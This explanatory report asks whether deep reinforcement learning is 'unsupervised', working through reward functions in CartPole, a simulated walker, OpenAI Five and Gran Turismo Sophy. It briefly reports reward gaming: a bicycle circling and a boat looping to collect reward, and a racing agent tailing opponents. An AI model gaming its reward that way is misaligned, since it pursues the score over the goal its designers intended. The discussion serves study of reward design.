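# Is deep reinforcement learning unsupervised? Reward design and the human supervision in it

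## Labels, rewards and the three kinds of machine learning

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that bring a high numerical reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go and video games, to control robots and to improve the reasoning of language models. Nobody shows the network the correct action for each situation, so people sometimes describe the method as learning without supervision. Critics answer that somebody usually wrote the rule that sets the reward. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing that "supervised" and "unsupervised" have technical meanings in machine learning that don't quite match their everyday ones.

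Textbooks commonly divide machine learning into three kinds, depending on whether the learner receives correct answers, data without answers, or a score for its actions. One small task can illustrate all three.

### One task, described three ways

Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, use the example of finding a spot with good mobile phone reception where coverage is poor. Suppose a small wheeled robot carries the phone.

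In **supervised learning**, the robot's builders start from examples that come with answers. A surveyor has walked through 500 buildings with a signal meter and marked the best spot on each floor plan. Each plan is an input, x, and the marked spot is its correct output, y, also called the label. The algorithm searches a family of functions for one, h, whose outputs lie close to the labels. A loss function L(y, h(x)) measures how far off each output is. For categories the usual loss is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss; for quantities it is the squared difference, (y − h(x))². Training looks for the h with the smallest average loss over the N examples:

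(1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, h(xᵢ))

Ideally, h will also do well in similar buildings that nobody has surveyed. A surveyor may sometimes mark the wrong spot, and the theory allows for such noise, but training still treats each label as the correct answer for its input.

**Unsupervised learning** has no marks to learn from. The robot now has a table of spots with a few measurements for each, such as wall thickness, height above ground and distance to the nearest window, but nothing that shows which spots are good. A clustering algorithm can still find groups in the table. The common k-means method places k centres among the data points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The resulting groups might be basements, stairwells and window bays. People still choose the measurements and the number k, and k-means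 minimises the squared distances between the points and their centres. But that quantity measures how tightly the groups fit the data, and it would be the same if the robot were looking for damp instead of a phone signal.

In **reinforcement learning** (RL), the robot drives around and reads the signal strength wherever it stops, without being given a survey or a table. The reading at location x is the reward, R(x), and the aim is to find the location x* where the reward is highest. Barto and Dietterich point out two differences from supervised learning. The learner gets its data points by deciding where to go, rather than from a fixed distribution. It also only has to find the best location, which doesn't require predicting the reading everywhere else. They add that the robot learns by remembering the location it found, so it can drive straight there the next time it needs a signal in the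 same area.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks that people can judge better than they can perform. Few people can play master-level chess or run a national power grid efficiently, but people can score attempts at either. By contrast, most people can read handwriting, so they can supply labelled examples of it even if they can't explain how they read it.

The feedback also differs. A surveyor's mark is *instructive feedback*, which gives the correct action whatever the robot did. A signal reading is *evaluative feedback*, which scores the action taken without showing whether another would have scored higher. Three bars could be the best reading in the building or the worst. The learner cannot turn the reading into a loss by calculating regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, R(x*) − R(x). As Barto and Dietterich observe, that calculation requires knowing x*, and a learner that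 already knew x* would not need the result.

They contrast the robot's task with looking up a name in a telephone directory. A reader who finds "Adam Smith" recognises it and stops. The robot can only tell which of two spots is better by comparing them, so it has to visit the worse one as well. This creates a conflict between exploiting what the learner already knows and exploring what it does not. Ordinary supervised learning avoids this conflict because its examples don't depend on what the learner does.

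### States, actions and returns

So far the robot has faced the same decision each time, where to stop. Most reinforcement learning involves sequences of decisions, in which each action changes what the learner can do next. At each time step t, the learner is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. It receives a reward rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ) and moves to a new state, whose probability depends only on the current state and action. This is a Markov decision process. The learner chooses actions according to its **policy**, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

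A robot in a corridor with five positions can illustrate the definitions. The layout comes from a toy example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field. Position 1 is a lift with no signal, position 5 is a window with a good signal, and a run ends when the robot reaches either. The robot starts at position 3 and moves one position left or right at a time. Reaching the window earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. This is a sparse reward, meaning one that arrives only when the task succeeds or ends.

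The learner's objective is the **return**, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The **discount factor** γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so a quicker route has a slightly higher return. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, a robot that heads straight for the window collects 0 and then 1, for a return of 0.9. A robot that first takes one step left needs four moves and gets 0.9³, about 0.73. At γ = 1 both routes return exactly 1, so the objective doesn't favour the direct one. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so from the middle of the corridor both directions are worth 0. Choosing γ is therefore a choice about behaviour, and *Reinforcement Learning* leaves it to the designer, along with the choice of reward function.

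The **value function**, V(s), is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The middle of the corridor has a value of about 0.38 if the robot flips a coin at every step, and a value of 0.9 if it always goes right. The learner has to estimate these values from the rewards it experiences. Those rewards come from the reward function, which is part of the problem.

### What the neural network replaces

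A policy for the corridor fits in a table with three rows and two columns. A robot that steers by camera would need a row for every possible picture, and even an 8 × 8 picture with 16 shades of grey can take 2²⁵⁶ forms, roughly 10⁷⁷, which is far too many to store. Engineers used to get around this by writing features by hand, such as a routine that estimated the distance to the nearest window, and letting the robot learn from those few numbers.

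Deep RL uses a neural network for this. The network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. It takes in the raw picture and outputs a probability for each action. A second network, or another output of the same one, may estimate the value function. "Deep" means only that the learned functions are many-layered networks.

*Reinforcement Learning* states that the method relies on the user to define the reward in order to encourage some desired behaviour. Researchers conventionally treat the reward function as outside the learner, even when the code that computes it runs on a robot's own processor, because it defines the task and the learner must not be able to change it at will. Some systems use a neural network to compute the reward, but that network needs its own training signal.

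### What one update does

Write J(θ) for the return that the policy earns on average with parameters θ. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of deep RL algorithms, raise J by moving θ a small step in the direction of steepest increase:

∇J(θ) = E[ (Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ; θ)) × R(τ) ]

Here τ is one complete run, or episode, R(τ) is its return, and E averages over the episodes that the current policy produces. ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ; θ) is the direction in which to shift the parameters θ to make action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. After the policy has acted, the update makes the actions in the episode more likely in proportion to the return. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, does this after every episode.

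The formula follows from the probability of an episode, which is a product of the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ removes the environment's terms because they don't depend on θ. The learner therefore needs no model of the corridor. It also needs no formula for the reward, because the update uses only the value of R(τ). The update would be the same if that value came from a signal meter, a game's scoreboard or a person pressing a button, so nobody can tell from the arithmetic where the judgement behind a reward came from.

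For example, suppose a single parameter sets the probability of going right at every position, starting at 0.5, with a step size of 0.5.

- The robot goes right twice and reaches the window, for a return of 0.9. One update lifts the probability of going right from 0.50 to 0.61.
- The robot goes left twice and ends in the lift. The return is 0, so the update is 0, and the failure changes nothing.
- The robot goes right, left, right, right. The return is 0.73, and the update reinforces all four moves with that same weight, the wasted step back included.

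As the last case shows, such methods need many episodes because only the average over many runs separates the useful moves from the useless ones. Practical algorithms reduce the noise by crediting each action only with the rewards that came after it and by subtracting a baseline, usually an estimate of the state's value. With the coin-flip value of 0.38 as the baseline, the first move of the successful run gets a weight of +0.52 and the first move into the failed run gets −0.38, so failed runs now affect the update too.

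A supervised learner with the same network would raise the probability of the move the surveyor marked, whereas the policy gradient raises or lowers the probability of whichever move the robot made.

### Why it can look unsupervised

The robot's training data contains states, actions and rewards, but nothing that marks the correct move. The robot gathers the data itself, and what it gathers changes as its policy changes. Once training starts, it can continue without the robot's builders. Some game-playing systems have learned without any human games to start from. *Multi-arm Bandits* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, describes reinforcement learning as "learning that can tell for itself when it is right or wrong", which a student might take to mean that nobody supervises it.

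The technical term does not fit, though, because unsupervised learning has no score for a task and the robot has one. This is part of why many textbooks treat reinforcement learning as a third category. The slides' phrase also needs qualifying. The robot can check for itself whether it has reached the window, but somebody decided that the window would count as 1 and the lift as 0. If those two numbers were swapped, the same algorithm and network, in the same corridor, would learn to park in the lift.

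### Three senses of "supervised"

Much of the argument over deep RL comes from using one word for three different things.

In the textbook sense, training is supervised when each input comes with its correct output, no matter who or what produced that output. For example, a bank can train a program to predict the profit from each credit-card applicant using the profits recorded in its accounts. This is supervised learning even though no person has judged any applicant.

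Training is supervised in a broader sense if human judgement about the task determines the training signal, whatever form the signal takes. This report calls that **supervision by source**. It covers the surveyor's marks, and it also covers a reward of 1 for the window if a person chose that reward because they wanted a working phone.

In the everyday sense, supervision means that a person watches training and intervenes, as a driving instructor does with a learner. Someone who follows the robot with a stop button and catches it at the top of the stairs is supervising it in this sense, even if the reward function doesn't account for the rescue.

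The corridor robot is unsupervised in the textbook sense because it has no labels, though this does not make its training "unsupervised learning" in the technical sense. It is supervised by source because its builders wrote the reward, and unsupervised in the everyday sense because it is left alone overnight. People who call deep RL unsupervised usually mean that it has no labels or no instructor present, while their critics are asking who decided what counts as success. The two sides could agree on every fact about the robot and still disagree about whether it is supervised, because they use the word in different senses.

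## The argument that a reward function is human supervision

The critics' case begins with the two numbers in the corridor, 1 for the window and 0 for the lift, and with the fact that somebody picked them. In steps, it runs like this:

1. Without a reward, a reinforcement learning algorithm cannot prefer one behaviour to another.
2. In practice, a person chooses the reward function.
3. Choosing a reward function is judging behaviour in advance.
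4. If a program or a neural network delivers the judgement, it is still that person's judgement.

Therefore deep RL, as people practise it, is supervised in the sense that people are the source of its reward function. This doesn't imply that anybody gave the learner correct actions or watched it train.

### Who decided that the pole should stay up

Balancing a pole on a cart is a classic exercise in reinforcement learning, and simple enough that the human decisions in it are easy to find. The pole is hinged to the top of a cart that rolls along a short track. At each step, the learner receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson published the problem in 1983, and programmers have rewritten it since. The scoring rules here come from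 *Cart Pole*, the documentation for the version in Gymnasium, a widely used library of practice environments. Every step earns a reward of 1. A run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the run reaches 500 steps.

The equations of motion determine how the pole moves after a push, but people decided that an upright pole is better than a fallen one, that a lean of 11 degrees is acceptable and 13 is a failure, and that 500 steps is long enough. If they had chosen a limit of 5 degrees, a controller that lets the pole sway by 8 degrees would get a poor score instead of a perfect one for the same behavior.

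The step on which the pole falls also earns 1, so the reward is the same on every step of every run and contains no information about the pole. Balancing earns a higher total because the run ends when the pole falls. A run that ends at step 400 earns 400, and one that ends at step 10 earns 10. If a programmer deleted the two failure rules and kept the rest, every run would return 500, including runs in which the pole hangs upside down most of the time. Because part of the human judgement can be in the stopping rules, premise 2 should cover them as well as the reward function.

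Gymnasium also offers the scoring of the original version, which gives 0 for each step and −1 for a failure. The user can switch between the two with one setting, without changing the physics. Under the older scheme without discounting, a fall at step 10 and a fall at step 400 both return −1, so lasting longer doesn't improve the return unless the run reaches the full 500 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the early fall returns about −0.91 and the late one about −0.02, so lasting longer does improve the return. Both schemes define failure the same way but differ in how much credit they give a long run that ends in failure, and whoever sets up the training decides how much to give.

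### Three versions of the case

Kory Mathewson of Google DeepMind gives the bluntest version of the argument in *The Reward Problem* (2024), where he says that reward comes from humans. In pole balancing, for example, people designed the environment, decided what was good, better and bad, designed a signal around those decisions, and wrote the function that computes it. Mathewson believes the same is true of every reinforcement learning environment he knows of, and asks readers to correct him if they know of an exception. His thesis is therefore a generalisation from cases, and a single good counterexample could limit it.

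Mathewson, however, regards human authorship of rewards as a bottleneck. He argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if a person has to write a new reward for every new task, because the tasks are too many and too varied. He distinguishes "the RL problem", how to maximise a given reward efficiently, from "the reward problem", where the reward comes from and who designs it. He complains that researchers have spent far more effort on the RL problem.

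Matthew Taylor, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argues from the working life of a project. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, finds people making decisions in five phases:

- **Identifying the problem.** Someone asks whether the task fits a Markov decision process, whether data or a simulator exists, and whether the likely gain justifies the cost.
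- **Formulating it.** People choose the actions, the state variables and the reward. Too many actions slow the learning down, and too few can rule out the best behaviour. The reward has to teach quickly and also lead to good results on the measure the business cares about.
- **Learning.** Developers pick the simulator, the algorithm, the network and its settings. They can also speed training up with demonstrations, feedback or advice. A pilot can demonstrate flying, while a layperson can say which of two attempts looked better.
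- **Deciding to deploy.** Someone judges whether the policy is good enough. A high score doesn't settle this. Taylor cites a bicycle that rode in circles and a boat that got stuck in a loop collecting reward, and in such cases people may have to go back and reformulate the task.
- **Maintenance.** When the needs of the business change, somebody has to work out how the reward should change with them.

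Only some of this is supervision by source. Commissioning a simulator or setting a launch date shapes the project but gives the learner no information about which behaviour is better. The evidence relevant to premise 2 comes from the formulation phase and the later moments when people return to it. Taylor concludes that reinforcement learning is "fundamentally human in the loop", and his five phases support that wider claim better than the claim about the training signal. He also limits the paper to tasks with real-world consequences and sets aside Atari and board games. Some of the best-known programs that learned without human examples play games, so the case for those has to rest on Mathewson or on a separate argument.

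Taylor later co-wrote a survey that makes the argument at greater length. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual framing "overlooks the significant human input and biases encoded in the RL problems". They divide the work into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and stress that a team may repeat the cycle several times because an evaluation can lead it to redefine the problem. Because Taylor is a co-author, the survey elaborates Taylor's position more than it independently supports it. It does usefully extend that position by calling reinforcement learning a human-in-the-loop method even when the finished agent works entirely alone. For example, a pole-balancing program can run with nobody present, but a person chose its 12-degree limit.

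### What an algorithm does without a reward

Premise 1 follows almost directly from the policy-gradient update, which leaves the policy as it was if every return is 0.

A constant return is less obvious, because then the individual updates do move the policy. Take a single decision in which the learner pushes right with probability p, and suppose that either push returns the same number, c. A push to the right shifts p upwards in proportion to c/p, and it happens with probability p. A push to the left shifts p downwards in proportion to c/(1 − p), and it happens with probability 1 − p. The average shift is

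p × c/p − (1 − p) × c/(1 − p) = c − c = 0

so the policy may wander by chance but has no tendency to go anywhere. This is also what would happen to the cart without its failure rules, when every run returns 500. The actual exercise escapes the problem because a constant reward per step still gives a larger return to a longer run.

Premise 1 seems safe, even though a learner can do other things without a reward. It can record how the pole responds to each push and build a model that predicts the next angle. The model can predict which pushes will keep the pole up and which will drop it, but this gives the learner no reason to prefer either outcome. The learner might also reward itself for reaching unfamiliar states, but then it has a reward, and we have to ask again who chose it.

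### Does the environment send the reward?

Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning usually show the agent and the environment as two boxes. An action goes from the agent to the environment, and a new state and a reward come back. Taken literally, the diagram contradicts premise 2, because the reward comes from the environment and no person chose it.

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, is among those who reject the idea that reward comes from the environment. The blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* credits Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii with putting the objection well and restates it with an example from perception. Photons exist in the world, but the brain constructs colour from the signals that reach it. On this view, reward is like colour. The world only changes from one state to the next, and the agent has to interpret the change as good or bad, so the reward mechanism belongs inside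 the agent.

This seems right for the cart. The simulator can compute the pole's new angle without any reference to success, and swapping one scoring scheme for the other doesn't change its physics. But the reply gives the critics only half of what premise 2 needs, because it shows that rewards don't come from the world without showing who built the part of the agent that does the interpreting. Evolution built that part in animals, but a programmer built it in the pole-balancing program, and premise 2 is about programs of that sort.

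The textbook picture conflicts with premise 2 less than it seems to. The scoring code sits in the environment's box, along with the cart and the track, only because the reward function is by convention placed outside the learner, and moving it to the learner's box wouldn't change who wrote it. Mathewson draws the natural inference that if the environment supplies the reward, the environment's designer contributed to it. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, criticise a broader habit of modelling environments and neglecting agents, which they call the "environment spotlight". Mathewson notes that an external reward lets researchers compare several agents against one standard, which they can't do if each agent has its own reward.

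The most serious objection to premise 2 is that some rewards might not be written by people. Mathewson's candidates include reward functions that evolve, agents that propose rewards for one another, and an agent that computes its reward from an internal monologue. He thinks an evolutionary search could work but might take a very long time, and adds that people would still judge whether the resulting behaviour was intelligent or interesting. This last point is weaker than the rest of his case, because a judgement made after training is not part of the training signal unless somebody feeds it back in. Premise 2 is best taken as it stands, as a claim about usual practice that allows exceptions.

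### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, seems to support the opposite view. It proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. A sufficiently capable learner would acquire perception, language and social skill while learning to get more reward, so these abilities would not need separate objectives.

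Taylor quotes this claim and agrees that reward can teach agents many different tasks. He objects that the framing hides a step, since the reward "must come from somewhere", and at present a person has to define it. Suppose Silver and colleagues are right, and the right reward would be enough for a learner balancing a pole on a cart to work out how poles swing and when to brake. Someone would still have had to decide that the pole should stay up.

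The two positions are therefore compatible on the main point, because one concerns what a reward can produce and the other concerns who supplies it. They differ on what counts as the normal case. Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, quote a passage in which Silver and colleagues list objectives "specified by a human-in-the-loop" among the special formulations that researchers use in place of a generic cumulative reward. Taylor considers human-specified objectives the normal case because, in his view, they cover practically every real application. Another passage that Vamplew and colleagues quote states that a single reward number can represent a weighted combination of several aims. This somewhat supports Taylor's position, since somebody would normally have to set the weights in an engineered system.

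Sutton's older reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from the claim in *Reward is enough* and work out what conditions a set of goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Even a complete account of which goals a reward can express would not determine which goal to give the cart, because "keep the pole up" and "knock it down quickly" are both easy to express.

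### Judging in advance, and by proxy

Premise 3 compares writing a rule to making a judgement. Mathewson describes the prevailing practice similarly, saying that people decide what good behaviour looks like and then program a reward for it. One objection is that the designers of the pole task never saw the behaviour they were supposedly judging. They had no opinion on whether the cart should go left when the pole leans 3 degrees to the right and is swinging back. Taylor's circling bicycle strengthens this objection. The designers called the circling unwanted, so it is hard to see how writing the reward was a judgement in favour of it.

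The designer of a reward function is like an examiner who writes a marking scheme. The scheme awards two marks for a correct unit and none for a missing one, and it applies to answers the examiner has never read. Some of those answers will earn marks that the examiner would regret on seeing them, but the examiner has still judged them, using a description that turned out to be too loose. The comparison supports a more careful version of premise 3, in which the designer judges *outcomes* by their description but doesn't judge the individual actions that lead to them. For the cart, the description is "within 12 degrees and 2.4 units", and it covers every run within those limits, whether the cart moves smoothly or shudders.

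Premise 4 then seems easy to accept, at least for a program that applies a fixed rule. A speed camera may photograph a thousand cars a day with nobody near it, but it still enforces the limit the authorities set. Likewise, the scoring code may return the number 1 many millions of times during training without deciding anything about poles itself. A neural network that has learned to score behaviour from examples is a harder case, because it will also score behaviour unlike anything its human judges saw, and it may do so in a way they would reject. Its scores then reflect partly their judgement and partly an extrapolation from it. This weakens the case for the word "still" in premise 4, but it does not make the network an independent source of aims.

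### If people choose every objective

One can accept all four premises by counting any choice of objective as supervision, but the conclusion is then trivial. People choose the objective in practically every kind of machine learning, so even k-means clustering would be supervised. "Unsupervised learning" would be an empty category, and calling deep RL supervised would not distinguish it from other methods.

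The critics make this point themselves. Taylor writes that reinforcement learning is human in the loop "like most machine learning", and refers to earlier work by Mathewson and Patrick Pilarski, who observed that in any such project people start the process, often clean the data, design the algorithm and define the objective. This doesn't weaken Taylor's case, since he aims to get researchers to study the human role, but it does weaken any attempt to use his observation to move deep RL from one category to another.

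The argument requires a way to distinguish human judgement *about the task* from the human choices that go into any piece of software. One test is to keep the data or the environment the same, change what somebody wants done, and ask whether the same objective would still work without changes. If it would, the objective contains no judgement about the task. The test has to be applied to the objective with its details filled in. "Maximise the return" works for every task in reinforcement learning, just as "minimise the average loss" works for every task in supervised learning, but only because both phrases omit the details that define the task. Ordinary labels fail the test, as they should. A surveyor who marked 500 floor plans for phone reception would have to mark them again to find damp.

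The reward in pole balancing also depends on what a person wants. With the same cart, track and pole, somebody could instead want the pole to hang still below the cart, or the cart to reach the end of the track as fast as possible. The 12-degree rule is there because somebody wanted the pole up, so under these new goals the old scoring would end runs early and reward the wrong behavior.

Next-word prediction, the first stage in training most language models, passes this test. The model assigns a probability p to the word that actually comes next in a text, and its loss is −log p. The loss is 1.61 if p is 0.2 and 0.11 if p is 0.9. The formula and the texts would be the same whether the developer wanted a translator, a poet or a programming assistant. People wrote the texts, but they were deciding how to finish their own sentences and had no view on the developer's task. A developer may select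 contracts to get a model that drafts contracts, but that judgement about the task affects the data, not the objective.

Profit is a trickier case, because a program that sets prices and receives the day's profit as its reward could move from shoes to insurance without any change to the reward. But that move changes the setting and keeps the aim. If the owner wants to empty the shop before the lease runs out, or a charity wants its medicine to reach as many patients as possible, the same reward encourages the wrong behaviour. Although the amount of profit comes from the accounts and many people share the aim of making it, someone still has to choose that aim for the program.

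**Clustering** is less clearly free of a task than it seems from the k-means formula, which is the same whatever the user is looking for. In *Clustering*, von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argue that nobody should treat it as a mathematical problem independent of its application, because the quality of a grouping depends on what the user wants it for. In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig (2015) attributes the hope that some method will find the "natural" clusters to a misguided wish for objectivity, and advises researchers to choose variables that are relevant to their question.

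A small example shows how such choices enter the objective. Suppose k-means has to sort three spots in a building into two groups. A is 1 metre from a window at ground level, B is 1 metre from a window and 4 metres up, and C is 7 metres from a window at ground level. K-means looks for the grouping with the smallest sum of squared distances between the spots and their group's mean. With both measurements in metres, that sum is 8 if A is paired with B and 18 if A is paired with C, so A and B go together. With only the height converted to feet, the sum for A and B rises to about 86, and A goes with C instead. The change of scale adds information about the task only if the user made it for a reason related to the task, such as stretching the height scale because damp collects near the ground. That user would have to undo the change if the task were to find a phone signal.

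By this test, then, supervision is a matter of degree. Deliberate scaling gives the algorithm information about which differences matter for the user's purpose, but not about which of the resulting groups is the damp one. The pole's scoring rules provide more, because they define what counts as failure. This difference is enough to answer the objection, which refutes the claim that any human choice of an objective is supervision, but not the claim that a reward written for a task is. Premise 3 withstands the objection if it covers only rewards that would have to change when the task does.

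### The missing premise in "a kind of supervised learning"

Some people take the argument one step further and conclude that deep RL is a kind of supervised learning. The four premises don't support that. To get there, they need a fifth: *any training whose signal comes from human judgement about the task is supervised learning.*

A reward function is not supervision in the textbook sense, because the pole-balancing code doesn't contain a correct push for any position of the cart. It gives a reward of 1 for a push to the left and would have given the same reward for a push to the right. Next-word prediction is the opposite case. It has a correct output for every input, the word that really followed, but its objective contains no human judgement about the developer's task. (Researchers often call it "self-supervised", because the answers come from the data.) Whether training has labels is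 therefore a separate question from whether somebody's aim fixed the signal.

A defender could adopt the fifth premise as a new definition. In *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, explains that he had used "supervised" in a similarly broad way, for all learning from concrete feedback, such as prediction accuracy or the score in a game. He then withdrew this usage as "an extremely unusual use of the term and probably a mistake". He settled on "reinforcement learning" as the name for the broad category, with supervised learning as an important special case.

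This reverses the proposed classification, although both start from the same feature, a signal of how well the learner is doing. In Christiano's view, supervised learning is the special case because the information the algorithm receives does not depend on its behaviour, so it does not need to explore and can reuse its data. Pole balancing lacks this property. If the learner never pushes right when the pole leans right, its data will not include the result of doing so, even though a person wrote all the scoring code.

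## What designers write into a reward function

The reward for balancing a pole consists of one number per step and a few rules for ending the run. Harder tasks usually get a weighted sum of several terms. Some terms describe the result the designer wants, while others describe a way of getting it, which comes closer to telling the learner what to do. **Reward engineering** is the process of writing, weighting and revising these terms until training produces the behaviour the designer wants.

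### Three terms for a simulated walker

In one common practice task, a two-legged figure learns to move forwards by turning six joints. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use it as their example of a reward designed by hand, and name its three parts: survival, forward movement and a penalty for control cost. With Gymnasium's default weights, the reward at each step is

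r = 1 + v − 0.001 × (a₁² + … + a₆²)

where v is the forward speed in metres per second and each a is the torque on one joint, between −1 and 1. A run ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than about 57 degrees.

The designer included the 1 to keep the figure upright. Standing still for a full run of 1,000 steps earns 1,000, and moving at 1 metre per second roughly doubles that. The speed term rewards movement in one direction, and the reward rises with speed without limit. The last term penalises effort, and the designer chose to weight it very lightly against speed. Full torque on all six joints subtracts 0.006 per step, which the figure can offset by moving 6 millimetres per second faster.

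Some terms depend on the task more than others. To make the figure travel backwards, the designer would have to change the sign of the speed term but could leave the other two as they are.

No term in the reward function refers to walking. A figure that hops at the same speed with its torso inside the limits earns about the same as one that walks. Anyone who reads the task's name knows the figure is supposed to walk, but the learner never receives the name.

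### OpenAI Five and the value of a barracks

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's base. OpenAI Five, a deep RL system, beat the world champions at it in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that it learned by playing against itself, without data from human games except in randomising which items its heroes carried. It could easily pass for a system that worked the game out alone. Its reward function, however, had about twenty weighted terms, including these:

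| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | Whole team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | One hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | One hero |
| Gaining or losing health, as a fraction of the maximum | 2 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
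| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | One hero |

The team drew up the list at the start of the project, based on its members' familiarity with the game, and later made only minor changes. It chose things that players generally agree are good. A newcomer to Dota 2 would not know how much barracks and gold matter.

The reward for killing an enemy is −0.6 because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which have their own rewards, and the total would otherwise be too large. For the health reward, Berner and colleagues used a curve on which half health is worth 0.72 of full health, so losing the second half lowers the reward about two and a half times as much as losing the first. They set this curve once and never tuned it.

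Before any adjustment, 833 units of gold earn a hero the same reward as winning the game. The system then subtracts the other team's average reward from each hero's own, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. It also multiplies everything except the reward for winning or losing by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and rewards from late in the game would otherwise far outweigh earlier ones. After forty minutes, the reward for a barracks has fallen from 6 to about 0.78. A setting called "team spirit" determines how much of each hero's reward its teammates share. Low values worked best early in training, when each hero still had to learn to fight.

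To see how much the full reward helped, Berner and colleagues ran a small comparison in which the learner received a reward only for winning or losing. They rated skill on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program about 100, and the version that beat the champions 254. The comparison run reached 155. It beat the hand-written program consistently, which surprised the team, but it needed far more practice than a run with the full reward. It played the early game poorly but had learned to coordinate fights later in the game. The run also used a planning horizon of an hour instead of three minutes, and it was much smaller than the main project, so 155 is not the limit of what a learner can reach with this simpler reward.

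The result shows two kinds of knowledge in the original reward. The term for winning defines the goal. Most of the other terms are advice on how to reach it, and the learner could discover at least some of that advice by playing more practice games. A critic can therefore point to a great deal of human judgement in OpenAI Five, but much of it was a convenience that reduced the practice needed.

Rewards meant as advice can also compete with the goal of winning. In *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a research platform for a simpler strategy game, the reward gives 10 for a win, 4 for each combat unit produced and 1 for each valid attack, so three combat units are worth more than a win. The paper acknowledges that these smaller rewards can add up to more than a win, and states that the designers picked the weights by hand "with very little tuning".

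### Racing, passing and manners

Sony's Gran Turismo Sophy drives in a realistic car-racing game. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe its reward as a hand-tuned sum with these components:

- **Progress:** the metres gained along the track's centre line since the last observation, counted only while the car is on the course.
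- **Leaving the course or touching a wall:** a penalty equal to the time spent doing so multiplied by the square of the speed.
- **Tyre slip:** a penalty when the tyres slide in a different direction from the one they point in.
- **Passing:** the metres gained on each opponent between 20 metres behind the car and 40 metres ahead of it, with an equal loss when the opponent gains.
- **Collisions:** a fixed penalty for any contact, and a further one for hitting a car from behind, which grows with the square of the difference in speed.

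The team used slightly different reward terms for Le Mans, the fastest of the three tracks. They dropped the tyre-slip term, made the off-course penalty proportional to speed instead of speed squared, and added a penalty for unsporting collisions.

The obvious reward for a race against the clock would be a fixed penalty for every moment on the track, so that the learner can score better only by finishing sooner. The team tried this, but the learner never completed the track, according to a passage from an early draft that a referee quotes in Nature's *Peer Review File*. With a reward for progress, it learned to complete the track within a few hours. In OpenAI Five, the designers' advice reduced the practice needed, whereas here some of it may have determined whether the learner succeeded at all.

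Rewarding progress was not enough to teach the agent to race. It learned to follow fast opponents because following earned plenty of progress without the risk of a crash, so the team added the passing term to the reward.

Sporting behaviour was harder to write into the reward, because human stewards judge racing collisions by ambiguous rules that depend on context, while the game only reports that two cars have touched. Wurman and colleagues tried basing penalties on who was to blame, but stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive. For the final races, the team penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and added extra penalties for the worse kinds. At Le Mans, a larger penalty for every collision made the agent timid, so the team gave it the separate term for unsporting collisions.

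Mathewson reads the Gran Turismo reward as a set of preferences that people could put into words and a developer then coded. That reading fits the collision terms better than the tyre-slip penalty, which the team added to help the car learn control, since nobody watching a race minds tyre slip for its own sake. One referee complained more broadly that the result had taken "plenty of human guidance" in the reward, the input features, the training situations and the choice of which trained version would race.

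### Human feedback between runs

The Gran Turismo team watched its agent follow, wrote a new term, and trained again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes this as a loop of proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating its behaviour, and revising the reward. The paper notes that this loop is jokingly called "graduate student descent". It is mainly about language models that now propose and revise rewards, but people have long followed the same loop by hand.

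Nearly all designers seem to write reward functions by trial and error. Knox, Allievi and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their published driving rewards for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), and all eight teams that described the process had used trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward that way.

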